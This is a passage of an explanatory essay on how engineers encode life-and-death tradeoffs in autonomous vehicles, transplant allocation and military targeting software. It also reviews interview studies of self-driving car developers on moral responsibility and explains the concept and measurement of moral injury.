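# Engineers who write life-and-death tradeoffs into AI systems: moral injury, diffused responsibility and refusal

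## How a choice between lives gets written into software

Some computer systems act in situations where lowering one person's risk of death raises another's. An automated car that moves away from a cyclist may move closer to oncoming traffic. A program that ranks patients for a donor lung places one patient ahead of another. Targeting software estimates how many civilians a strike would kill, and an officer compares the estimate with a limit. A life-and-death tradeoff is a choice of this kind. Advance specification means fixing how a system will make that choice before the situation arises and before anyone knows whom it will affect.

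Engineers do much of that specifying. They might feel less concern for the people at risk because they are far from the victims, share authorship with others and act through a machine. The work might also leave them with moral injury, the lasting psychological, social or spiritual harm that can follow when people do, fail to prevent or witness something that violates their deep moral beliefs. Some engineers refuse to do it. Direct evidence is limited. Researchers have interviewed a modest number of developers, and no published study appears to have measured moral injury in engineers who do this work. Most claims about them are inferences from research on soldiers, laboratory volunteers and other professions.

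### Four ways to specify a tradeoff

The simplest method is an explicit rule. In the US-led air campaign against Islamic State, the rule on civilian deaths was an equation, "NCV = 0", according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*. NCV stood for the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of civilian casualties an operation could cause without approval from senior leaders. The cutoff also depended on the value of the target. Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, put it at 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander, in remarks that appear in +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation of Israeli targeting software.

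Applying a cutoff requires a casualty estimate. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a US military briefing, describes one calculated from the area affected, the population density there, and a multiplier called the casualty factor. The method does not account for weapon malfunctions, delivery errors or civilians passing through. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, the Pentagon has since dropped cutoff values from its estimation method, and Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch objected that planners had been forced to discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable when they had to use a cutoff. Commanders still make the tradeoff for each strike, but outsiders no longer have a figure to dispute.

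Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks of the Gaza war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas member it targeted. One officer recalled the limit falling to five and then rising again. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports a similar New York Times finding that mid-ranking officers could order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The army denies using blanket limits and says it weighs each target individually. The officers said the army set these numbers and gave no indication that a programmer chose them.

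Engineers are closer to the decision when the method is a tradeoff weight, a number in a system's objective that sets how much one kind of harm counts against another. For example, from 2005 to 2023 the Lung Allocation Score ranked American transplant candidates by two predictions, the number of days each would live in the next year without a transplant and the number in the first year after one. The formula subtracted twice the first number from the second, so urgency counted double. The score that replaced it gives 25 points out of 100 to urgency and 25 to expected survival after transplant. A national transplant network set that balance after public consultation. Any change to such weights moves some patients up the list and others down.

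Weights do the same job in vehicle trajectory planning, the part of an automated car's software that decides where the car will be over the next few seconds. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published a planner that works in four steps:

1. It generates many candidate paths and gives every road user a risk score on each one. Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely injury, on a scale from 0 to 1.
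2. It sorts the paths by validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is available only if nothing better exists. Overtaking a cyclist too closely fails this test as long as the car can stay behind.
3. It computes a cost for each path in the best available group. The risk part of the cost is a weighted sum of the overall risk, the inequality of risk between people, and the greatest harm anyone could suffer, with a discount for the risk of road users who brought the danger about.
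4. It drives the cheapest path, then starts again.

The harm estimate uses speed, mass, angle and point of impact. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age and gender, and declined to rank death against lifelong disability. They tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Compared with the selfish planner, their planner reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by more than it increased the risk to the car. In the simulated crashes, harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under these two planners, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of crashes.

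They wrote that the weights should come from a social consensus among road users. The software needed values to run, though, so they set all the weights equal for the simulations.

When a system learns from training examples, nobody writes down the criterion. Lavender, the Israeli system that +972 Magazine investigated, learned the characteristics of known militants and scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for resemblance to them. Human Rights Watch (2024) explains that developers of such systems set instructions and parameters, while the algorithm derives its working assumptions from the data. People instead choose the examples and the cutoff score. A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data, which made the system more likely to select civilians.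 He said this had bothered him. Another officer described attacking at a lower score on days when targets ran short. The army says such systems only assist its officers, and that an analyst independently verifies every target.

The loosest method is to give the machine a broad goal and let it find the means. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) describes a car planner with three possible goals, which are to keep risk low for the car itself (selfish), for other road users (altruistic), or on average across the two (collective). At one simulated T-junction, the car turned left ahead of another vehicle under the selfish goal and stopped to let it pass under the other two, although nobody had written a rule for T-junctions. Over 683 scenarios, replacing the selfish goal with the collective one raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent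 and cut other road users' risk by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The altruistic goal did worst on overall risk because it shifted so much risk onto the car, which someone who chose it out of kindness might not have expected. The person who sets a goal also has the least detail to examine, and experiments have found that people cheat more when they can give a machine a goal instead of a rule.

Real systems mix these methods. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner uses a rule (the maximum acceptable risk) in addition to its weights. The collective goal in Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner also includes a weighting, because averaging two risks counts them equally.

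### A worked example

Suppose a car can take only two paths. Path A gives one pedestrian a 0.10 risk of death. Path B poses no risk to the pedestrian but gives each of the car's four passengers a 0.03 risk of death.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | One pedestrian | Four passengers |
| Risk of death for each | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Total expected deaths | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Worst individual risk | 0.10 | 0.03 |

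A planner takes path A if it minimises total expected deaths and path B if it minimises the worst individual risk. Both aims have respectable defenders, because the first loses fewer lives and the second avoids concentrating danger on one person for the benefit of others. Tolksdorf and colleagues note that critics of the 2022 planner made the related complaint that some of its principles can directly oppose each other.

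An engineer can add the two criteria together with weights. Let T be the weight on total risk and M the weight on worst individual risk. Then:

- cost of path A = 0.10 T + 0.10 M
- cost of path B = 0.12 T + 0.03 M

The car takes path A when 0.07 M is less than 0.02 T, that is, when M/T is below 2/7, or about 0.29. At a ratio of 0.25 it therefore endangers the pedestrian, and the expected toll over 1,000 such encounters is 100 deaths, all of them pedestrians. At 0.30 it takes path B and endangers the passengers, and the expected toll rises to 120 deaths, all of them passengers. Equal weights also give path B, though they can look like a way of not choosing.

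The example simplifies the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built. Their worst-off term measures the greatest possible harm regardless of how likely it is, and their overall-risk term averages risk across road users, whereas the example adds it up. With five people in the scene, averaging alone makes the worst-risk criterion count five times as much relative to overall risk. The averages are 0.020 for path A and 0.024 for path B, and if everything else stays the same, the crossover drops from 2/7 to 2/35.

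A one-in-ten risk of death is far higher than in normal driving. Most risks in the 2,000 simulated scenarios were so close to zero that the researchers compared only the 100 highest. But the tradeoff remains when the risks are smaller. If every risk in the example is divided by 10,000, the crossover stays at 2/7, and 10 million encounters produce the same 100 or 120 expected deaths. A large fleet can constantly meet small conflicts like this in how hard its vehicles brake and how much room they leave. The Munich ethics institute IEAI points out that even such mundane decisions determine which road user bears more of the risk.

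### The trolley problem

Public discussion has mostly focused on more dramatic cases. In the best-known trolley case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may do so. In a second case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think this is wrong, although it would also kill one person to save five. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, follows the philosophers Judith Thomson and Frances Kamm in using "the trolley problem" to mean the question these cases raise: why may some people, by some means, kill a few to save more, when others may not?

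The comparison with automated cars became popular around 2015. Researchers at MIT built a website, the Moral Machine, where millions of people judged cartoon crashes, such as one where a car must kill either three grandfathers or four toddlers. The same team found that people wanted other people's cars to minimise overall harm but their own car to protect its passengers. Nyholm reports two hostile replies. John Harris argued that a society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation rather than gut reactions to cartoons. Nassim JafariNaimi argued that the framing reduces ethics to counting and leaves out the uncertainty of real situations. Nyholm still finds the comparison useful, partly because listing the differences shows what matters about real cars.

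Developers can trade lives without programming a car for trolley dilemmas. Many call these dilemmas irrelevant to their work, and they may well be right that a car will seldom face a certain death on either side. But the worked example involves a trade between lives with no certain death and no forced crash, only two small sets of risks and a weight. Geisslinger and colleagues likewise replace the question of who dies with the question of who is put at what risk. In the closest older case, which Kamm devised in 1996, someone must program a driverless ambulance in advance either to rush dying patients to hospital even if it runs over pedestrians, or never to do so.

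### Who decides, and when

The bystander at the switch has seconds to act, alone and only once, with the victims in view. A driver who swerves is in much the same position, and so, often, is a soldier under fire. An engineer sets a weight at a desk, perhaps years before the crash, with time to run simulations and ask colleagues. The engineer therefore can't plead panic, which excuses a good deal in a driver, but can change the weight later.

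The engineer's victims are statistical victims, people who will foreseeably be harmed but whom nobody can identify when the decision is made. An engineer who sets the ratio at 0.25 can predict about 100 pedestrian deaths per 1,000 encounters, but not who will die. Lavender's users were in a similar position about its mistakes, which one source told +972 Magazine were "treated statistically." According to the magazine's sources, an internal check of several hundred names had found the system about 90 percent accurate, and at its peak it marked some 37,000 people. If the error rate held across the list, it marked roughly 3,700 of them by mistake.

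Every car in a fleet applies the same weight, so a bad one can affect many more crashes than one driver's bad judgment. Military software spreads its settings just as widely. Maven, the Pentagon system that sifts satellite, drone and intelligence data for potential targets, supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. Maven's advocates say it makes targeting more accurate and less harmful, but *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence for either claim.

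The decision is also usually split among several people. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a casualty estimate combines the work of several groups. One technical group is responsible for the weapon-effects tables, Oak Ridge National Laboratory provides the population density tables, and the Joint Staff's targeting division writes the policy and oversees the automated tools.

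*Self-Driving Cars* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2017) distinguishes designers, who help decide the system's direction and answer for higher-level decisions, from coders. Coders largely implement what designers specify, and are responsible for the lower-level decisions. In the worked example, a designer decides that worst individual risk should count and how heavily, and a coder turns that into a function that runs in milliseconds. Borenstein and colleagues admit that the line is not always sharp. In the averaging step, for instance, a coder who divides by the number of road users has altered the policy, possibly without noticing. They endorse a rule under which everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system shares moral responsibility for its foreseeable effects. The designer who picked the ratio could foresee the hundred deaths, but it is harder to say whether the coder could, because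 that depends on whether anyone explained what the number was for.

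## What developers of self-driving cars say about their own responsibility

The most direct evidence of how developers see their own responsibility comes from one project at the University of Basel. Between March 2022 and July 2023, its researchers interviewed 46 people who design, test, manage or regulate self-driving cars. They asked who bears moral responsibility, as opposed to legal or financial liability, for what a car does in a collision, and what the car should do in two imagined crashes where somebody had to die.

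### Who accepts responsibility

*Bearing the weight* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2024) reports the answers of 24 experts working in Switzerland. Twelve agreed that as programmers or designers they would carry some of the responsibility themselves, but they meant different things by it. One said that if a car they had helped to design caused harm, "then I will surely blame myself" for not having considered the situation before. Another thought engineers should make the vehicle as safe as is reasonable, and saw this as no different from designing anti-lock brakes. A third said that engineers who know what is safe have a duty to speak up, even if nobody lets them act on it. Only the first of these answers mentions self-blame, and none of the experts the paper quotes expected to feel guilty about having preferred one life to another.

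Five experts said they carried no responsibility. Milford and colleagues suggest that the experts' jobs may explain this, since a few of them did not work on the software that plans a car's movements. One audited data, and another, a transport strategist, prepared data for self-driving cars. The strategist would "feel bad" after programming a car that went wrong, but as an ordinary member of the public would not blame the engineer. This is close to what philosophers call agent-regret, which is regret at having caused harm, even without fault. If no expert is in both groups, the paper does not classify how the remaining seven saw their own responsibility.

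Nine experts said the manufacturer was responsible. One reasoned that a company sells its employees' work and has other people check it, so it is also responsible for "all the mistakes that I do". An expert who held the company responsible could still accept a share, but four went further and said that nobody should hold programmers personally responsible. One of them blamed "people on the management level", who approve the product and decide to put it on the road. Another asked, "Who had the moral responsibility when Oppenheimer was making the atomic bomb?" This expert thought it would be going too far to blame a 23-year-old just out of school who had programmed one part of a car, and that responsibility had to stay with people higher up.

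J. Robert Oppenheimer was the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, so the comparison with him excuses a junior programmer but not a senior engineer, and several of the interviewees were senior. The expert who made the comparison also qualified it, saying that a young programmer whose shortcuts compromised the whole system would be a problem, and that one who noticed something wrong might keep quiet for fear of losing the job.

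Some of the worries were legal. One expert wondered "What will happen to me" after a collision. Another believed that a driver who kills someone in Europe can face criminal charges, whereas nobody is criminally responsible when a programmed car kills someone, and could not reconcile the two. Moral injury has much more to do with a bad conscience than with fear of prosecution, though either can make an engineer careful.

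### Doubts about their own judgment

The interviewers then asked the Swiss experts where their moral views came from and whether those views were good enough to guide the code in a collision. Eleven mentioned their upbringing, often their parents or religion. Only one described a moral outlook built on deliberate reflection. Eight thought their own views were inadequate for the task, four were unsure, and two thought they were adequate. One of the doubters objected to being "just one person". Another expert thought a personal framework would be sufficient but not ideal, and explained why: "way too ambitious, performance driven, aggressive, risk taking".

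Seventeen of the 24 wanted an outside ethical framework, and 13 thought programmers would find one helpful. One said that a scientist who discovered that their own algorithm was killing people "would not feel good", and that programmers would therefore be happy to follow a guideline.

One programmer of self-driving cars said of programming a dilemma without clear guidance, "personally I would refuse to do that". The refusal covered only cases where the right answer is unclear, which this programmer thought typical of trolley-like situations. The same person held the company absolutely responsible for its cars. In practice, the refusal would probably achieve little, because a planner like the one Geisslinger and colleagues built can't run without weights. Either a colleague would set them or the planner would use default values.

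Milford and colleagues conclude by warning that developers face the possibility of moral injury as long as nobody has settled who is morally responsible or which moral framework applies. They base this on earlier literature about moral injury. They did not measure symptoms, and nothing in the interviews shows that any of the 24 interviewees had suffered lasting harm.

### Two imagined crashes

Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, analysed what all 46 experts thought a car should do in a fatal dilemma. The sample consisted of a Swiss group of 24 and an international group of 22. The project's data record, *Proactive Ethical Approach to Responsible Automation (PEpp)*, lists this paper and the 2024 paper under the same round of interviews, so the 24 experts in the 2024 paper are almost certainly the Swiss group. Adding the two papers' samples to get 70 would therefore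 count those experts twice. The figures on personal responsibility come from the Swiss group alone, and the later papers give no matching figures for the other 22.

In the first vignette, a car rounds a blind bend, comes upon two pedestrians in the road and must hit one. The interviewers did not describe the pedestrians, and asked what the experts would want to know about them before programming the car. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After an expert answered, the interviewer changed the facts to see whether the answer would change, for instance by saying that there were more people in the car, or that one of the pedestrians was pregnant or on the wrong side of the road.

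Of the 46 experts, eight changed their minds about both crashes, six only about the blind bend and two only about the boulder. Another 11 wavered without committing to a new view. One of them first said that a company would surely want to save a school bus full of children, partly for its public image, but then got stuck because "you're still killing one person". Thirteen did not change their minds about either crash, and six gave no usable answer. So 27 experts changed their minds or wavered under gentle questioning, which fits the doubts the Swiss experts had about their own judgment.

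The experts gave five main reasons for changing their answers or standing by them:

| Consideration | Experts | In one expert's words |
|---|---|---|
| Saving more lives | 17 | "we wanna minimize damage" |
| Obeying the rules of the road | 10 | "roads are for cars" |
| Who accepted or created the risk | 10 | the occupant "has decided to take the risk" |
| The personal worth of the people involved | 5 | "How valuable are they to society?" |
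| Protecting the car's occupant | 3 | "the people within the vehicle have to survive" |

Some experts gave more than one reason, so the counts overlap.

The 17 who talked about numbers did not all hold the same view. One would save 1,000 people rather than a single person but saw no "very strong rational reason" to prefer saving two over one. Putting that view into code would require an exact threshold between those cases. Some argued on practical grounds that steering away from a group is safer, because a car can predict one person's movements better than a group's. The paper also quotes an expert who rejected deciding by numbers because doctors may not kill a healthy person to save ten patients with the organs.

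Developers who put traffic rules first often had safety in mind as well. One feared that a car leaving its lane to avoid a crash would end up in a worse one, and that a programmer who started listing exceptions would never finish. Another was prepared to have the car strike whoever was in the road illegally. A developer who disagreed called the idea of a pedestrian's "wrong side" unethical because it takes public space away from people.

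Eight of the ten experts who appealed to risk did not change their answer about the boulder, however many occupants the interviewer added. They argued that someone who rides in a car has accepted a danger that a person on the pavement has not. One expert applied this even to children in the car, since their parents had put them there. Three experts would instead protect the occupant in all circumstances, and one of them had heard from several companies that occupants come first.

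The five experts who weighed personal worth gave the most troubling answers. One would choose Nelson Mandela over Charles Manson. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) recounts that in 2017 Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out accident algorithms based on personal attributes. Years later, a few of these experts spoke in favour of what the commission had ruled out.

Milford and colleagues describe the remaining six as evasive, deflective or avoidant, even when the interviewer gently pressed them. One said the car might brake in time. Another would steer away from the nearer pedestrian to gain more room to stop. A third saw no correct answer and said that a car unable to tell the pedestrians apart should toss a coin. If such coin tosses could not be made very rare, the interviewee said, people should "stop the technology". A fourth objected that "The car does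 not only have these two options" and wanted a decision based on how risk is distributed, applying several principles at once.

"Evasive" seems a harsh word for some of this. The expert who asked for a distribution of risk was describing fairly accurately how a planner with tradeoff weights works. The interviews don't show whether these people were avoiding an unpleasant subject or correcting a badly posed engineering question, and both are equally possible.

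A third paper from the same interviews deals more directly with blame. *'That's just weird'* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2025) reports that 16 of the 46 experts maintained that a car does not itself decide to kill anyone, because its decisions come from outside. Several traced those decisions to the designers and others to the training data. One insisted that "Somebody human must have been in charge at some moment". Another thought that a response fixed in advance has "intent behind it" and so is not quite an accident. The other 30 did not raise the point, which does not mean they disagreed with it.

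These 16 did not blame the machine, but it is harder to identify which person is responsible. One expert doubted that anyone could trace "who forced that decision", whether a member of an ethics committee, the person writing the code or somebody else. Another thought this confusion could help, because a bereaved family might accept a death more easily if there was no "face to blame". The lack of an identifiable person to blame might also suit the developers.

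### Do trolley problems matter to engineers?

Many engineers think questions like these are misguided. Fifteen of the 24 Swiss experts raised the subject of collisions, and six of the 15 thought dilemmas too rare to take seriously. Andrew Chatham, an engineer at X, a research division of Google's parent company, made a similar argument in 2016, saying that X's cars had never had to choose between a baby stroller and a grandmother. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* quotes him as saying that a dilemma would usually mean "you made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier" and that the answer is almost always to brake hard. Chatham still accepted responsibility, describing himself as "a moral software engineer" whose job was to keep the car out of such situations.

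Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues (2021) developed the objection in a panel discussion, *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles*. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, argued that a trolley problem assumes a car that can read a scene perfectly and predict how badly each person will be hurt, and that no car was close to doing this. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, added that situations with exactly two possible outcomes, both fatal, are a tiny and improbable fraction of those a car could face. A good driver slows down on a narrow street in case someone steps out, and Kuipers argued that developers should teach cars to recognise such earlier moments, when they can still avoid the dilemma.

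Koopman mainly objected that trolley problems had drawn attention away from more pressing matters, above all how companies decide that a car is ready for the road. The panel could point to a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was built on a Volvo whose own collision-avoidance system was disabled whenever Uber's driving system was running. The official investigation reported simulations in which Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 scenarios and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Nobody had programmed the car to choose between two lives, and Koopman saw a poor safety culture as the deeper cause of the crash.

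Koopman gave another example from his own team's work, a commonly used computer vision system that repeatedly failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. An engineer who wanted to save lives would do better to fix this failure than to debate whom a car should hit.

Milford and colleagues reply in their 2025 paper that fatal dilemmas are rare, but some cars will still meet one because millions of cars drive billions of miles a year, and their software will respond in some way. This is true, but it doesn't show that dilemmas deserve as much attention as a car's failure to detect someone in a raincoat.

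The objection is weaker for ordinary driving, because routine choices such as how hard to brake also distribute risk. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* treats those choices as more serious than the occasional dilemma. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) take a similar position, accepting that stark life-and-death cases are unlikely in routine driving and studying its smaller conflicts instead.

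In one interview study, 18 experts considered a car stuck behind a cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines, an empty oncoming lane and a passenger late for a meeting. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the traffic rule. In the Basel interviews, ten experts treated rules as the top priority. The two groups answered different questions, so the findings don't conflict, but they suggest that attachment to rules depends a good deal on whether breaking one would kill somebody.

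The panel also conceded more than its headline suggests. William Widen, a law professor, had seen a research system in which the user could set any risk weighting for each person in a scene. Koopman doubted that a car could value people individually in real time with high accuracy, but he expected that separate safety software might include some ethical guidelines, such as whether to hit a utility pole and rely on the airbags rather than strike a pedestrian or cyclist. An engineer would have to write that tradeoff between the people inside the car and the people outside it into the software.

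The launch decision that Koopman wanted people to discuss is itself a life-and-death tradeoff. Widen used the phrase "losses now, gains later" for the policy of releasing cars before they are safer than human drivers, in the hope that they will improve. Both the people who die in the early years and those whom better cars save later are statistical victims. On this view, the gravest choice belongs to whoever approves the launch, as it did for the expert who blamed management. Widen suspected that a line engineer can do only so much by whistleblowing.

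In the latest exchange, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair defend trolley cases in a 2025 book as a "laboratory of the mind" that isolates a moral question from the details of real accidents. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, answers on behalf of an imaginary engineer. Hölzer grants that the cases illustrate basic moral principles, but argues that a book offering practical advice can't ignore probabilities or the severity of injuries, and that current systems can't reliably detect age or always count the people in front of them. Hölzer would make braking the default in a crash.

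Hölzer also found what looks like a serious error in the book's evidence. The book cites a study in which people could choose equal treatment instead of picking a side, and reports that 81.6 percent still preferred to save more lives. But the study's supplementary data appear to show that 81.6 percent chose equal treatment and 17.9 percent chose to save more lives. If Hölzer is right, the popular preference for saving more lives depends heavily on whether people are offered another option.

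The Basel vignettes also forced a choice between two deaths, so fewer than 17 experts might have chosen saving more lives if the interviewers had offered equal treatment as an answer. One expert proposed tossing a coin and was counted among the six who gave evasive answers. Marilyn Wolf, another member of Koopman's panel, mentioned that the philosopher John Taurek had suggested a coin toss many years earlier to give everyone a chance of survival.

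The objection therefore works against using trolley cases as a specification for a car, but not against the smaller tradeoffs of ordinary driving.

### Limits of the interviews

The most obvious difficulty is that the participants held different jobs. *Proactive Ethical Approach to Responsible Automation (PEpp)* reports that the project recruited mainly programmers and developers, but also managers, directors and other professionals. Of the 24 Swiss experts, nine had programmed a car's decision-making or developed another part of a self-driving car, and eight were general programmers in automation and control. Of all 46 participants, 33 had direct experience of development, a group that includes chief executives and people who tested cars on public roads. The papers do not break down the answers by role. The finding that half accept some responsibility therefore covers a mix of professionals,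 and the share among people who set tradeoff weights could be higher or lower.

The researchers chose likely candidates and asked them to suggest others. People who agree to spend an hour discussing ethics with bioethicists may well be more conscientious than their colleagues, or keener to appear so. Nearly all the interviewees worked in Western countries, and many were not speaking their first language. The interviewers tailored their challenges to each person's first answer. This drew out reasons, but Milford and colleagues acknowledge that it means the considerations can't be ranked against one another. The counts show how many people raised a point, and with samples of 24 and 46 they are poor estimates of what the industry thinks.

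A larger gap is that every statement about guilt is hypothetical. Neither the 2024 paper nor the two that followed describe a participant whose own code had killed someone. The expert who would "surely" feel self-blame and the one who would only feel bad were both making predictions, and either could be wrong. An engineer who faced an investigation, learned the victim's name and saw the family grieve might feel far more guilt than an interview question would prompt. Or a company's lawyers and a long chain of contributors might leave the engineer feeling that the death had little to do with him or her.

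The developers of the Uber car in Tempe would be obvious people to ask about their responsibility. Prosecutors dropped their criminal investigation of the company in March 2019, and Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control*, sees the case as typical of a tendency to hold the users of self-driving cars responsible rather than their programmers. Engineers who aren't publicly blamed have little reason to come forward, and may have legal reasons not to.

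## What moral injury is and whether an engineer can have it

The concept of moral injury comes from the treatment of soldiers. Warning that developers could suffer it means applying the concept to people who work at desks, and whether it fits them depends on what moral injury requires.

### From betrayal to transgression

Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who worked with American veterans of the Vietnam War, introduced the idea of moral injury in 1994. He had noticed that veterans usually recovered from horror, fear and grief once they were home, unless someone had also violated their sense of "what's right". *Defining Moral Injury* (Smith, 2026) traces how Shay turned this observation into a three-part definition. On this definition, moral injury occurs when much is at stake and a person with legitimate authority betrays what's right. A commander who lies to troops about whom they are attacking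 could cause them moral injury even if they did nothing wrong.

In *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (2009), the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues extended the concept to wrongs that people commit themselves, fail to prevent, witness or merely learn about. Shay's *Moral Injury* (2014) distinguishes the two versions by who did the wrong, and glosses Litz's version as "I did it".

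Nobody had studied moral injury systematically in 2009, so Litz and colleagues relied on research about killing. In one study, Vietnam veterans who had killed someone in light combat had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than veterans who had been through heavy combat without killing, a difference that danger alone does not explain. Litz and Kerig noted in their *Introduction to the Special Issue on Moral Injury* (2019) that few professionals outside military circles had considered whether harming others injures the person who does it.

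Psychiatry's main diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR, has since expanded its category "Religious or Spiritual Problem" to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". The American Psychiatric Association's board approved the change on 13 December 2024, and the association published it in the manual's September 2025 update. Moral problems now include "experiences that disrupt one's understanding of right and wrong", or one's sense that oneself, other people or institutions are good. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, 2025) quotes the full entry, which does not contain the term "moral injury", and the manual's statement that the conditions in this part of it "are not mental disorders". The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's headline, *Moral injury officially recognized as mental health condition*, therefore overstates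 the change. A clinician can now record that an engineer came for help with a moral problem, but this is not a diagnosis of a mental disorder.

### How the injury is supposed to develop

Litz and colleagues set out a causal model, which runs roughly as follows:

1. **Event.** A person does, fails to prevent, witnesses or learns about something that seriously breaks a moral rule.
2. **Violated belief.** The person recognises that it conflicts with their own moral beliefs, either at the time or later.
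3. **Blame.** The person looks for an explanation. Blaming a permanent flaw in one's own character does the most damage, and blaming unusual circumstances that have passed does the least.
4. **Guilt or shame.** Guilt is about a particular act and often leads people to make amends. Shame is about the whole self and makes people want to hide.
5. **Withdrawal.** The person conceals what happened and avoids others, and so never meets the acceptance that might have softened the self-judgment.
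6. **Lasting impairment.** As time passes, the person becomes more certain of being unforgivable. Memories intrude, feelings go numb, and some people drink heavily, take reckless risks or sabotage their own successes.

When the blame falls on somebody else, as in Shay's version, anger and lost trust are more likely than shame.

Litz and colleagues called the model preliminary, and their evidence for it was patchy. In one study of veterans, guilt about combat accounted for 30 percent of the unique variance in intrusive memories and avoidance, but only 8 percent of the unique variance in the overall severity of post-traumatic stress. In another, of 1,248 Vietnam veterans, guilt explained part of the link between exposure to atrocities and later illness. Both results fit the model, but the veterans were reporting on a war long past, and such data can't show that the steps happen in the proposed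 order.

### Three conditions it resembles

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) begins with a threat. The person must have faced death, serious injury or sexual violence, seen it happen, or learned that it happened to a close relative or friend. Fear plays a large part, and the diagnosis requires people to relive the event and avoid reminders of it. Moral injury may involve any of this but, as VanderWeele and colleagues point out, does not have to. An engineer who reads an accident report about a stranger would usually not meet the first condition for PTSD. (The diagnosis also covers repeated exposure to gruesome details at work, which might include someone who reviews crash footage for a living.)

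Moral injury is harder to separate from post-traumatic stress and depression in practice than in theory. In *The role of measurement in moral injury care*, Griffin, Warner and colleagues (2026) found severe symptoms of moral injury in 33 of 645 American veterans, health workers and first responders who had been through a morally troubling experience. Only three of the 33 had normal scores for both post-traumatic stress and depression.

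Burnout is exhaustion and detachment after prolonged stress at work. It doesn't require a moral violation, so an engineer can burn out while working on payroll software. The Human Flourishing Program (2025), the Harvard research group that worked for the DSM change, lists burnout among the possible results of neglected moral injury, so an engineer could have both.

Moral distress is the concept closest to moral injury. The philosopher Andrew Jameton used the term in 1984 for the distress nurses feel when institutional constraints keep them from doing what they know is right. Later writers extended it to dilemmas and to uncertainty about what is right. VanderWeele and colleagues count moral distress as moral injury once it persists. In *Compromised Conscience* (2021), Lentz, Smith-MacDonald and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of police officers, paramedics and firefighters and found that researchers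 had not settled whether moral distress and moral injury differ in kind or only in severity.

If moral injury differs from moral distress in how long it lasts, an engineer can have moral injury even if no car has hit anyone. An engineer whose manager insists on a tradeoff weight that seems wrong has moral distress that day. If it still torments the engineer a year later, VanderWeele and colleagues would call it moral injury.

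### Exposure is not injury

A potentially morally injurious event is one that could cause moral injury, whether or not it does. Griffin and colleagues report that most studies have used questionnaires about such events, even though most people who go through one never develop serious problems. Newer scales measure the aftermath.

| Scale | What people rate | Score for probable moral injury |
|---|---|---|
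| Moral Injury Events Scale (MIES) | Their exposure to morally troubling events | None, since it measures exposure |
| Moral Injury Outcome Scale (MIOS) | 14 statements about shame and lost trust, scored 0 to 56 | 37 in an Australian sample, with no agreed general cutoff |
| Moral Injury and Distress Scale (MIDS) | Six questions on exposure, then 18 reactions to one event over the past month, scored 0 to 72 | 27 |

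Exposure to morally challenging situations is much more common than moral injury. Nilsson, Ohlsson and colleagues (2025), in *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, surveyed Swedish veterans of foreign deployments. Of the 1,940 who replied, 504 (26 percent) reported a morally challenging situation. One recalled commanders forbidding a rescue when attackers struck a nearby police post. Only eight of the 504 (1.6 percent) reached the cutoff of 37 on the Moral Injury Outcome Scale, although about a fifth had at least mild symptoms.

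The American survey from which Griffin and colleagues drew their 645 people found higher rates of both exposure and probable moral injury than the Swedish one. Of its 1,232 participants, 47.3 percent reported at least one potentially morally injurious event and 6.0 percent screened positive for probable moral injury. That 6.0 percent equals about 13 percent of those exposed, roughly eight times the Swedish rate.

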